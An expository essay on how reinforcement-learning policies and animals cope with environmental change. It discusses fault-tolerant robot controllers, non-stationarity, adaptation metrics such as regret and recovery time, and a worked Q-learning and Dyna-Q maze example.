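# Fluid and crystallized adaptivity: why trained reinforcement-learning policies fail when the environment changes, and how animals cope

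## The two kinds of adaptivity and the background they need

In *From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schilling, Ritter and Ohl (2019) named two kinds of adaptivity that an animal or a machine can have. Crystallized adaptivity is the slow optimisation of behaviour for a well-defined, fixed problem. Fluid adaptivity is the capacity to cope quickly with variation that the earlier optimisation did not cover. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Schilling and colleagues claimed that the established algorithms for this usually fall short of the fluid adaptivity that animals show.

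Owaki, Aonuma and colleagues (2021), in *Leg amputation modifies coordinated activation of the middle leg muscles*, filmed crickets on a spherical treadmill before and after amputating legs. An intact cricket walking fast uses a nearly tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. After losing both middle legs, the crickets walked in a trot, setting down diagonally opposite legs almost together. In representative trials, fast walking speed was 6.22 body lengths per second before the amputation and 4.75 after it, though single trials do not establish how much the injury slows crickets.

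A robot can do much worse than the cricket after a lesser injury. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot with an arm on its back and weakened one leg motor at a time. A controller with no provision for faults failed immediately when a calf motor dropped to a tenth of its strength or stopped working. Averaged over six joints, that controller survived a dead motor in 29.4% of trials, compared with 80.8% for a system trained with weakened motors. The comparison with the cricket is imperfect because the cricket still had four sound legs and the robot had to balance an arm. The second system's higher survival rate also shows that much of the first controller's failure came from a lack of training with weakened motors.

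### Reinforcement learning in brief

Researchers usually describe the learning problem as a Markov decision process. At each moment $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and returns a number, the reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a walking robot whose state is a list of 48 numbers: the speed and tilt of the body, the commanded speed, the position and velocity of each of twelve joints, and the previous action. An action is a list of twelve target positions, one per joint. The reward rises when the robot matches the commanded speed and falls when it collides with something or strains its motors.

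The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. Here it is a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 0.97 for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. A reward one second away therefore counts about 22% as much as an immediate one ($0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$).

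Many algorithms also estimate values. The value of an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, a classic method, corrects this estimate after every single step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The term in brackets is the target (the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in $s'$) minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 0, the best action in $s'$ has a value of 20, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then 18, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.8. If the values are stored in a table,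 each step updates one entry.

The walking robots above instead learn by proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the policy network directly and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate values. Both methods need a great deal of experience. Gravina and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, and Zhong and colleagues ran 80,000 rounds of updates.

Once training ends, engineers typically freeze the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) and copy the network to the machine that will use it. The network still turns observations into actions, but rewards no longer change it. A zero-shot test puts such a network in a variant of the environment that it never trained on. Its behaviour can still vary while its weights are frozen, because its actions depend on its inputs, which may include a record of recent events.

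Neither $P$ nor $r$ in these formulas has a time index, because the textbook problem assumes that the rules of the environment don't change. In a non-stationary environment, the rules change while the agent is in it, and values learned under the old rules may not hold under the new ones. Run and Ding (2026) therefore write the whole decision process with a subscript $t$ in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of policies that adapt without updating their weights.

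### The 2019 definitions and their ambiguity

The terms "fluid" and "crystallized" come from psychology. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into a fluid part, the ability to solve new reasoning problems with little help from prior learning, and a crystallized part, the use of knowledge and procedures already acquired. John Horn, Cattell's former student, illustrated the difference with a puzzle. Of 100 hospital patients, an even number have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra writes $x+\tfrac{1}{2}(100-x)\cdot 2=100$. A child who doesn't know algebra may notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so the total is 100.

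Schilling and colleagues borrow this distinction in a single sentence that cites Cattell's 1971 book. Both pairs of terms contrast what is stored from experience with the ability to handle something new, but the parallel is otherwise weak. Cattell and Horn could compare people using tests of each ability, such as vocabulary for crystallized ability and abstract series and matrices for fluid ability, while the 2019 terms come with no test. A large vocabulary is also useful in many unfamiliar situations, whereas crystallized adaptivity ties behaviour to one problem. Horn held that crystallized ability develops from experience through the earlier use of fluid ability. Schilling and colleagues reverse this order, since evolution, which they count as crystallized adaptivity, produced the brains that now react fast.

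Schilling and colleagues wrote a position paper, which reports no new experiment. It argues from the examples of six-legged walking and reversal learning, a test in which the experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded options without warning. The evidence comes from earlier studies, several of them by the same researchers. The walking example is less direct than the paper's title suggests, because the method it criticizes is an evolutionary algorithm. In 2015, Cully and colleagues used that method to build a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot. After losing a leg, the robot searched the repertoire for a gait that still worked. Schilling and colleagues grant that this deals well with damage, but object that a fixed repertoire suits a single lasting change better than constant change, such as the shifting leg timing of an insect walking in a curve. They support this objection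 with reasoning and a diagram of simulated footfalls.

They favour a controller with one module per leg instead. Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues (2013) report in *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* that it copes with the loss of up to two legs, as insects do. But engineers built that controller by hand, so its success isn't evidence that a learning algorithm can produce one like it. The 2019 paper also doesn't show a reinforcement-learning policy failing on a six-legged body. For that, one has to look at later work, such as the simulations by Zhong and colleagues.

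A further difficulty is that the definitions use two different criteria to separate the two kinds of adaptivity. In the introduction, the criterion is speed. Crystallized adaptivity needs a huge number of passes through a task, while fluid adaptivity is part of the finished policy and "can react much quicker than the adaptivity that shapes the skill". This criterion is loose, since the time scales given range from seconds to fractions of a lifetime, which could include weeks of practice. In the closing discussion, the criterion is the goal of the adaptation. Crystallized adaptivity means "the optimization of agent behavior with respect to a well-defined problem", and fluid adaptivity means preparing an agent to "cope with variations to the previously learned strategies".

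The criteria of speed and target can classify the same case differently. The 68 kg robot of Gravina and colleagues changes its gait in mid-walk when a motor loses power, so it is fluid by speed. But its training weakened a random joint at a random moment in every episode. By target it is therefore crystallized, because it is still solving the problem it was optimised for, though a broad one. Retraining a policy for an unforeseen fault is fluid by target, because the variation is new, but crystallized by speed, because the response is slow.

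Some results meet both tests. Zhong and colleagues trained their robot only on weakened motors, then jammed a joint on the real machine. The robot stayed upright in 19 of 20 trials of the easiest of three pick-and-place tasks. In the hardest, it stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials but completed the task in only 9. It is debatable how new a jammed joint is to a system trained on weakened motors.

Defining fluid adaptivity by both speed and novelty comes closest to the ability Schilling and colleagues credit animals with, since their conclusion describes flexible responses to fast changes "not encountered during training". Under this definition, whether a response counts as fluid depends on prior training. If Zhong and colleagues had included jammed joints in the simulator, the same reaction to the same fault would no longer count as fluid. Researchers can check what a robot's simulator contained,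 but they have no such record for a cricket, whose ancestors may have lost legs for millions of years.

### Robustness, in-context adaptation and relearning

An agent can keep performing in any of three ways after its environment changes, and people often call all three "adaptive" without distinguishing them.

A behaviour is robust if it still works after a change without being adjusted. A person in thick-soled boots crosses gravel with the same stride as on pavement. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on a flat simulated surface, and the real robots crossed grass, gravel, sand and mud. A common way to get such results is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical or visual parameters during training. Yu and colleagues varied mass, friction and link length between episodes.

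Robust policies cope with only a limited range of changes. Wu and colleagues compared several policies trained with failing motors. All of them coped while a motor had lost less than about 60% of its force, but two simpler designs deteriorated severely once the loss passed 90%. Using one behaviour for all conditions can also be a poor compromise. Hou, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots*, trained a single network on healthy, locked and unpowered legs. It used a slight scraping gait for both the healthy and the locked condition, walked worse than before when healthy, and learned almost nothing about unpowered legs. A single policy can avoid this compromise, though. Yu and colleagues trained one policy across a set of amputations, and it reached 105.3% of the original policy's speed on the undamaged robot.

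In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour driven by recent experience held in memory, with frozen weights. For example, someone who slips once on a wet floor takes shorter steps for the rest of the corridor. The policy of Gravina and colleagues adapts this way when a motor fails, without receiving any signal of the failure. It reads its last three sets of sensor values, which span 0.04 seconds, and compresses them into 32 numbers. During training, a second network was given the true condition of every joint and produced 32 numbers that the policy learned to match. In use, the policy runs without the second network and has to infer the fault from the way the body moves. Most of the benefit came from adding one earlier set of readings to the current one; longer histories helped only marginally. Zhong and colleagues infer the fault explicitly, using a separate network that outputs a fault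 probability for each of twelve joints and identifies the right joint about 0.05 seconds after the failure.

Relearning is a change in behaviour through further updates to the weights or stored values. A person with a new artificial leg practises for weeks. Run and Ding set the two kinds of adjustment side by side in symbols. With relearning by gradient descent, the weights $\theta$ move, in a direction computed from the new experience $\tau$ through an error measure $\mathcal{L}$:

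$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid o_t)$$

With in-context adaptation the weights stay as they are, and the action depends on the current observation $o_t$ together with a context $C_t$, the record of recent events:

$$a_t\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid o_t,C_t),\qquad \theta\ \text{unchanged}$$

The second formula also suggests a way to tell in-context adaptation from robustness. Run and Ding propose holding the observation fixed, swapping the context, and checking whether the policy changes its action in the direction that the new context supports. If the action stays the same and still works, the policy is robust. This test would be useful for the outdoor robots of Yu and colleagues, whose controllers take in readings from the previous three time steps and respond when something slows or blocks a leg. Some of their apparent robustness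 to mud may therefore be adaptation.

An engineer can tell definitively whether an artificial agent has relearned by checking whether its weights have changed. In an animal, memory and learning both alter the nervous system, so the experimenter usually has to infer which was responsible from how fast behaviour changes and how well the change carries over to the next problem.

### Kinds of change

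Run and Ding classify changes by what changes, in what pattern, and how openly. Driving supplies an ordinary example of each.

The change may be in the reward, as when a delivery firm starts paying its drivers by the parcel instead of by the hour, and they now earn more by driving differently on the same roads. It may be in the dynamics, or how the world responds, as when ice doubles the stopping distance. It may be in the observation, as when fog hides the markings on an unchanged road. Or it may be in the effect of actions, as in a hired car where the lever that works the indicators in the driver's own car starts the wipers. Each change spoils a different part of past experience. Old successes become bad examples after a change of reward, while a change in the effect of actions leaves a record of commands that no longer do the same thing. These categories overlap (a dead motor alters both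 what a command does and how the body moves), and Run and Ding list further sources of change, including the time available and who collected the data.

The pattern of change can be abrupt, like a burst tyre; gradual, like brake pads wearing down; or recurring, like rush hour. Each requires a different use of memory. After an abrupt change, the agent should notice quickly and discard what it believed before. Under gradual drift, it does better to average over recent experience and let old evidence fade. If conditions recur, it should keep its old knowledge, which will be right again when they return.

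Finally, a change may be announced, for example by a roadworks sign, or unannounced, as when the council retimes traffic lights overnight and drivers find out only by waiting. An announced change mainly tests whether the agent can use the announcement, while an unannounced one requires it to work out from its own results that something is different. Sometimes the agent gets that evidence only after it has made the harmful decisions.

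Run and Ding combine the three answers into a label. The swap in a reversal-learning test is "reward/abrupt/partial", where "partial" means that the agent can detect the change only through its consequences. A motor failure in mid-stride is also abrupt and partial, but it changes the dynamics instead of the reward. Domain randomization alone does not fully prepare a policy for such changes. If a simulator draws new friction values for each episode and then keeps them fixed, the policy trains in many environments but never experiences a change during an episode. Run and Ding point out that such a policy may handle every new environment well and still fail when the environment changes partway through an episode.

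Success under one pattern of change is weak evidence of success under another. A policy that uses only recent events does well when conditions drift in one direction, while a policy that keeps its whole history can do well when old conditions return. Run and Ding therefore ask that a test of any memory mechanism include one case in which the agent should discard its old experience and one in which it should recover it.

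## How each kind of adaptivity is measured

Reinforcement learning already has measures that fit the two kinds of adaptivity Schilling and colleagues named. For crystallized adaptivity, researchers measure how well, or how soon, an agent solves a fixed problem. For fluid adaptivity, they compare the agent's performance before and after the environment changes.

### Performance on a fixed task

The plainest measure is the final return, the total reward per episode that an agent collects on its training task once learning has levelled off. Returns from different tasks are hard to compare because each task has its own scale. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which tested learning algorithms on a large set of Atari video games, therefore rescaled the scores of each game to a common range. A common version of this today is the human-normalised score, as written out in *Random Latent Exploration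 for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

Scores are rescaled so that random button-pressing gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores for the game Breakout of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a professional human tester. An agent with 16.1 points therefore gets 0.5, and an agent with 300 points gets 10.4. A few scores as high as 10.4 can dominate an average over many games, so *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores.

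Researchers also measure sample efficiency, or how much experience the agent needs. They can set a target score and count the steps taken to reach it, or set a number of steps and compare scores. The Atari 100K benchmark sets the number of steps at 100,000 in each of 26 games, about two hours of play per game. On this test, Feigenbaum and colleagues scored 0.84 with an existing algorithm and 0.72 after enlarging its network about fivefold. Averaging the value estimates of five networks of the original size raised the score to 0.96, close to the human reference, but took about eight times as much computing time.

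None of these numbers measures how an agent would perform if the game changed, because the agent plays the same game throughout. An agent could earn the same high score at Breakout through a general skill at returning balls or through a routine that works only at one ball speed. Sample efficiency measures only how quickly an agent learns a game from scratch. An agent that learns Breakout in two hours could need another two after the paddle shrinks, or longer if its old habits interfere.

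### The gap between training and unseen variants

A simple test of fluid adaptivity is to train an agent on some variants of a task and test it on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi)=R(\pi,\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}})-R(\pi,\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of related environments. A context, such as the number from which a game generates a level, specifies one environment in the family. $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the sets of training and testing contexts, and $R$ is the policy's expected return over a set of contexts. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, researchers usually train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels. If an agent averages 9 points on the training levels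 and 6 on the full range, its gap is 3.

This is a zero-shot test. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts such tests with those used in transfer learning and meta-learning, which allow several episodes of adjustment. But a policy with memory can still adapt within a test episode, so a small gap may reflect either robustness or in-context adaptation.

A small gap may also reflect incompetence, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that several methods of generating training levels achieved small gaps because their agents did poorly on both training and test levels. The gap can also shrink because the test levels are easier. The 2021 survey therefore recommends the test score as the main measure, and the gap only for breaking ties and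 for users who mainly need assurance about how an agent will perform in use.

### Drop, recovery time and dynamic regret

When the environment changes during an agent's life, the obvious thing to measure is the immediate loss. *NovelGym* (2024), a test platform for agents that meet unexpected changes, defines it as

$$I_{\text{novelty}}=S_{\text{pre-novelty}}-S_{\text{immediate post-novelty}}$$

where the two $S$ terms are the agent's scores just before and just after the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) measures the drop with adaptation switched off, which isolates robustness. It then records performance after one episode of new experience, the level at which performance settles, and the number of interactions needed to get there.

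The drop in performance can miss a failure to adapt. One of the dissertation's test worlds is a grid where the agent fetches a key to open a door. If a different key now opens the door, the old policy is likely to fail and the drop is large. If the door is now permanently unlocked, the old policy still fetches the key and reaches the goal as before, so the drop is zero. Yet the agent makes a needless detour, and may never discover that the door is unlocked unless it explores.

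Dynamic regret registers the detour, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the environment as it now stands. Run and Ding define it, in slightly shortened notation, as

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\text{dyn}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V_t^{*}(s_t)-V_t^{\theta}(s_t)\right]$$

Time $t$ runs until the test ends at $T$, and $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. $V_t^{*}(s_t)$ is the expected return from that state under the best policy for the environment at time $t$, and $V_t^{\theta}(s_t)$ is the expected return under the agent's own policy, which has weights $\theta$.

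Recovery time is the delay before the agent again performs close to the best possible level:

$$T_{\text{rec}}=\text{the smallest } k\ge 0 \text{ for which}\quad \bar{J}^{\,\theta}_{\tau+k}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\bar{J}^{\,*}_{\tau+k}$$

The change happens at time $\tau$, and $k$ is the delay after it. $J^{\theta}$ is the agent's performance at a given time, and $J^{*}$ is that of the best policy for the current environment. The bar marks an average over $w$ consecutive measurements, starting at the time shown, which smooths out noise. The fraction $\alpha$ sets how close to the best counts as recovered, for example 0.9. Run and Ding also add up performance over the first $K$ measurements after the change, which combines the depth of a collapse with its length:

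$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\tau:K}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}J^{\theta}_{\tau+k}$$

An example shows why one number is not enough. Suppose a test lasts 1,000 episodes, the best possible score is always 100, and the environment changes at episode 500. Agent A scores 100 until the change, falls to 0 for 100 episodes and then returns to 100. Agent B scores 90 throughout. If each episode counts as one time step, with $w=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the measures are as follows.

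| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90 | 90 |
| Dynamic regret | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Drop at the change | 100 | 0 |
| Recovery time | 100 episodes | 0 (nothing to recover from) |
| Total score in the first 100 episodes after the change | 0 | 9,000 |

If agent A loses 100 points in each of 100 episodes and agent B loses 10 points in each of 1,000, they have the same average and the same regret, but only A collapses and has to recover. The difference may not matter for a game-playing program, but for a walking robot, 100 falls are probably worse than 1,000 slightly slow walks. Regret reflects this only if the reward function penalizes the damage from falling.

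Recovery time also depends on $\alpha$ and $w$, so a published recovery time means little without both values. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.95, B never counts as recovered, although it performs exactly as it did before the change. If $w$ rises to 100 with $\alpha$ at 0.9, A's recovery time falls to 90 episodes, because the averaging window extends forward and can include ten zeros.

Regret, for its part, depends on how much the environment changed. Run and Ding summarise this in a variation budget:

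$$B_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(\lVert P_t-P_{t-1}\rVert_\infty+\lVert R_t-R_{t-1}\rVert_\infty\right)$$

$P_t$ and $R_t$ are the transition probabilities and reward function at time $t$. The double bars denote the size of the change from one moment to the next. In the example, only the change at episode 500 adds to this sum. An agent that faced ten such changes would have a harder task, and its regret would not be comparable with A's or B's.

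### A small drop from a low starting point

B does not drop, but it was never as good as A was before the change. In *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated robots that steer towards a goal. Between rounds, a language model rewrites each robot's movement settings after reading reports of the last round, while a small network learns which actions to take. From round 16, without warning, the robots turned less effectively. They also continued each system from the same saved state without the change. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the change from what the robots would have learned anyway.

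One system pooled the robots' reports and erased the network's learning after every round. Another kept this learning and used only each robot's own reports. The first system could lose less time to the change than the second, yet still take longer to finish its tasks in the changed environment. The time lost, compared with continuing in the unchanged environment, therefore measures how sensitive a system is to change, not how well the robot navigates.

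Dong and colleagues also tested a system that followed the language model's rules directly. It passed almost all its final tests, but only after additional failures while adapting, which a test at the end of training would not have shown. The study covers three runs of one navigation task, so it shows that the measures can give different results, but not how often they do.

### New tasks and changing tasks

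In zero-shot tests, as in domain randomization, the task changes only between episodes. The 2021 survey's formal definition requires the context to stay the same throughout an episode, so a high score does not show that an agent can cope with a change midway. When an agent enters a new level with an empty memory, everything it observes is evidence about that level. If the rules change midway, its memory mixes evidence about the old rules and the new ones, and it may be halfway through a plan that no longer works.

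If the experimenter clears an agent's memory when the task changes during its life, the test measures how fast the agent can adapt from scratch. Run and Ding regard a different case as central for policies with frozen weights, in which the memory holds evidence from both before and after the change. An agent that succeeds in that case may still fail on new tasks, since it may cope only with a few recurring changes in a narrow family of environments.

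### Efficiency in learning something new

The measures so far ignore how much preparation the agent had. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" high performance on almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines the intelligence of a system as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is

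$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

$T$ now stands for a task, $\theta_T$ for the skill level that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ for the value placed on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. The priors $P_T$ are the relevant information the system starts with, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information it gains in training. The generalisation difficulty $GD_{T,C}$ measures how far the behaviour needed in the test departs from what the initial system and the training already supply. A system that uses twice as much total information as another to solve the same task at the same difficulty gets half the credit.

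Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is trained on two points, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly, although storing them was no use during training. Similarly, the simplest policy for a fixed problem may discard information that the agent will need after the problem changes.

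Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, since a response scores lower the more of it came from training. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because Chollet defines its terms by the length of the shortest possible computer program, and no general procedure can find that length. The formula is mainly used to design tests.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces these quantities with something countable. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score for a level is

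$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the human baseline. Ten people try each game, and the baseline comes from a middling performer among those who complete the level, such as the third of five. The cap of 1.15 limits the credit for beating the baseline. If the human needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. If the agent needs 20 actions, it scores 25%. Without squaring, these scores would be 10% and 50%, which the foundation considers too generous to wasteful play. Later levels also carry more weight, with the fifth counting five times as much as the first.

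In official runs, the ARC Prize Foundation stops an agent when it has used five times the median number of actions people needed for a level. An agent that needs 100 actions where people needed 10 would therefore normally score zero, instead of the 1% it would get without the cutoff.

The action count includes exploratory moves but excludes the agent's internal reasoning and everything it learned before the test. The foundation deals with prior training separately, by keeping most of the games private and focusing its official ranking on systems not specially prepared for the benchmark. The score comes close to measuring fluid adaptivity because it rewards solving new games in few actions. However, later levels build on the rules of earlier ones, so a high score is weaker evidence that an agent can abandon a rule that has stopped working.

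### The corresponding measures in animals

Reversal learning tests that ability. Experimenters commonly report trials to criterion, the number of trials an animal needs to reach a set standard, such as nine correct choices out of ten. On the first problem, this number resembles the number of samples an agent needs to reach a target score. After the reversal, it resembles recovery time, where nine out of ten corresponds to $\alpha$ and the block of ten trials corresponds to $w$.

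The number of errors after a reversal resembles dynamic regret, since each error loses reward that the best policy would have earned. If the correct option is always rewarded and the wrong one never is, 14 errors give a regret of 14 rewards. If the options are rewarded on 80% and 20% of trials, each error loses 0.6 of a reward on average, so 14 errors give a regret of 8.4. As with agents A and B, two animals can make the same number of errors but recover differently. One may make all 14 on the first 14 trials and then choose perfectly, while the other spreads them over 60 trials and takes much longer to reach the criterion.

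The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. A well-trained animal keeps choosing the option that used to be rewarded, so its accuracy at first falls well below chance, whereas an animal that never learned the original problem shows hardly any drop. Even a perfect learner would get the first trial after the swap wrong, because nothing signals the change. The best policy in the regret formula already knows about the swap, so neither animals nor machines can avoid some regret after an unannounced reversal.

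## Why learned values mislead after a change

A maze small enough to work through by hand shows where an agent's mistakes after a change come from. At a fork, F, the agent chooses between a short route, which reaches the goal in two moves by way of square A, and a long route, which takes four moves by way of B, C and D. It can't turn back. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and no other move earns anything. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, each Q-learning update simply overwrites the old estimate:

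$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+0.9\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

### Closing the short route

The agent starts with a table of zeros and explores. Its first trip along the long route sets the value of the last move, from D, to 1. The second trip sets the move from C to 0.9, the third sets the move from B to 0.81, and the fourth sets the long option at the fork to 0.729. On the short route, the first trip sets the move from A to 1, and the second sets the short option at the fork to 0.9. From then on, a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, takes the short route.

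Now a wall closes the passage between A and the goal, and an agent that runs into it ends the trip with nothing.

| Trip after the closure | Choice at F | Short option at F | Move from A | Long option at F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 1 | short | 0.9 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2 | short | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 3 | long | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

The agent hits the wall on its first trip but makes the same choice on the second. It updated the value of the short option when it stepped from F to A, and at that moment A's value still reflected a reward one move away. The drop in A's value affects the choice at F only after the agent walks from F to A again. If the short route had ten moves and the wall stood at the end, the agent would fail ten times before switching routes. A lower learning rate also delays the switch. At 0.1, the agent makes nine failed trips on the two-move route instead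 of two.

In their 2019 paper, Schilling and colleagues argue that closing a passage of this kind makes the experience of other paths relevant again, but that standard reinforcement learning has "no memory for such suboptimal paths" because better alternatives overwrite them. In the trace, however, a table of action values does keep this memory. The long option's value stays at 0.729 throughout, and the agent chooses that option as soon as the short option's value falls below 0.729.

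The claim does hold for squares before the fork. A square one move before F has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which comes entirely from the short route because the update takes only the maximum. After the closure the correct value is 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, but the table still has 0.81 until the agent passes through on its third trip. Even at the fork, the table has a nonzero value for the long route only because the agent had taken that route four times. After three trips that value would still be zero, and the closure would leave the agent with no reason to prefer either way.

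Other ways of storing what the agent has learned keep less information. If the agent stores one value per square instead of one per action, it stores only 0.9 for the fork, which records nothing about the second-best route. It still has values for squares B, C and D, but it can use them only if it also knows which move leads to B.

A stored policy has a different weakness because the more strongly it favors an action, the less a failure of that action changes it. In the usual softmax form, which turns a preference score for each action into a probability, the correction to the chosen action's score is proportional to one minus its probability. If the policy picks the short route with probability 0.999, a failure therefore changes that route's score 500 times less than it would at a probability of 0.5 (0.001 against 0.5). This is one reason engineers often reward a policy for staying somewhat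 random.

A neural network that estimates action values lies somewhere in between. It has an output for the long route, but all its outputs share weights, so thousands of updates on the short route can shift that estimate too. Many such agents train on a limited store of past experience, and once the store no longer contains trips along the long route, nothing corrects the drift. The 2019 claim is therefore a fair warning about deep networks trained on recent data, but not about Q-learning itself. This drift is a separate problem from the decline in learning ability that long training can cause.

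### Opening a shortcut

After the third trip, the short option has a value of zero in the table. If someone then takes the wall down, a greedy agent will never find out, because it takes the long route every time and the reward it earns there confirms that route's value of 0.729. An agent that keeps to its usual route will run into a new obstacle on it, but it won't discover a new opening elsewhere, like the unlocked door in the key-fetching test, unless it goes to look.

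The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. If the agent picks at random on a tenth of its visits to the fork, it tries the short route on 5% of trips. It needs two such trips, one to correct the value at A and one to correct the value at F, so it switches after 40 trips on average. But random choices rarely uncover a shortcut that requires several unpromising choices in a row. If it required five, each with a probability of 5%, the agent would take it about once in 3.2 million attempts.

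Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning includes two mazes they designed to separate these cases, and *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university course handout, reproduces the results. One of the agents tested, Dyna-Q, keeps a model of the maze, which records where each move led and what reward it brought. Between real steps, it replays moves from this record and updates its values as if it had just made them. In the small maze above, replaying the move from F to A after the first failure would immediately set the short option's value to zero and prevent the second failure.

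In the blocking maze, the short path closes after 1,000 steps and a longer one opens on the other side. Dyna-Q gets no reward for a while, then finds the new opening. In the shortcut maze, a shorter path opens after 3,000 steps while the old one stays open, and Dyna-Q doesn't switch to it in the remaining 3,000 steps. Its model doesn't include the shortcut, so planning only reinforces the longer path.

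A variant called Dyna-Q+ does find the shortcut. When it replays a move, it replaces the recorded reward $r$ with

$$r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that move in reality, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. A neglected move thus becomes more attractive until the agent plans a trip to check it. Because the bonus enters the planning, it can draw the agent through a long series of moves, which random choices can't do. In the small maze with $\kappa=0.01$, the two neglected moves together need a bonus of 0.729 to compete with the long route. Ignoring the small bonuses along the familiar route, that takes about 1,500 steps, or some 370 trips.

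With a larger $\kappa$, the agent would find an opening sooner but would also make more visits to passages that are still closed. Even so, Dyna-Q+ beat Dyna-Q in the blocking task before anything had changed, probably because the bonus made it explore more widely at the start. In the shortcut maze, its early lead shrank a little as it kept checking walls that hadn't moved. The right amount of checking depends on how often the world changes, which the agent usually doesn't know.

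### What three kinds of controller store

Dyna-Q is partly model-based, since it uses a learned model of what actions lead to. Plain Q-learning is model-free, since it acts from stored values. A third type of controller stores a successor representation, a set of predictions about which places the agent will visit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as the expected discounted number of future visits to each state. Counting from the next square, so that the numbers match the maze, the formula is

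$$M^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}(s_{t+1}=s')\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right],\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise, and $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving there. The agent computes a value by multiplying the predicted visits to each state by that state's reward and adding up the products.

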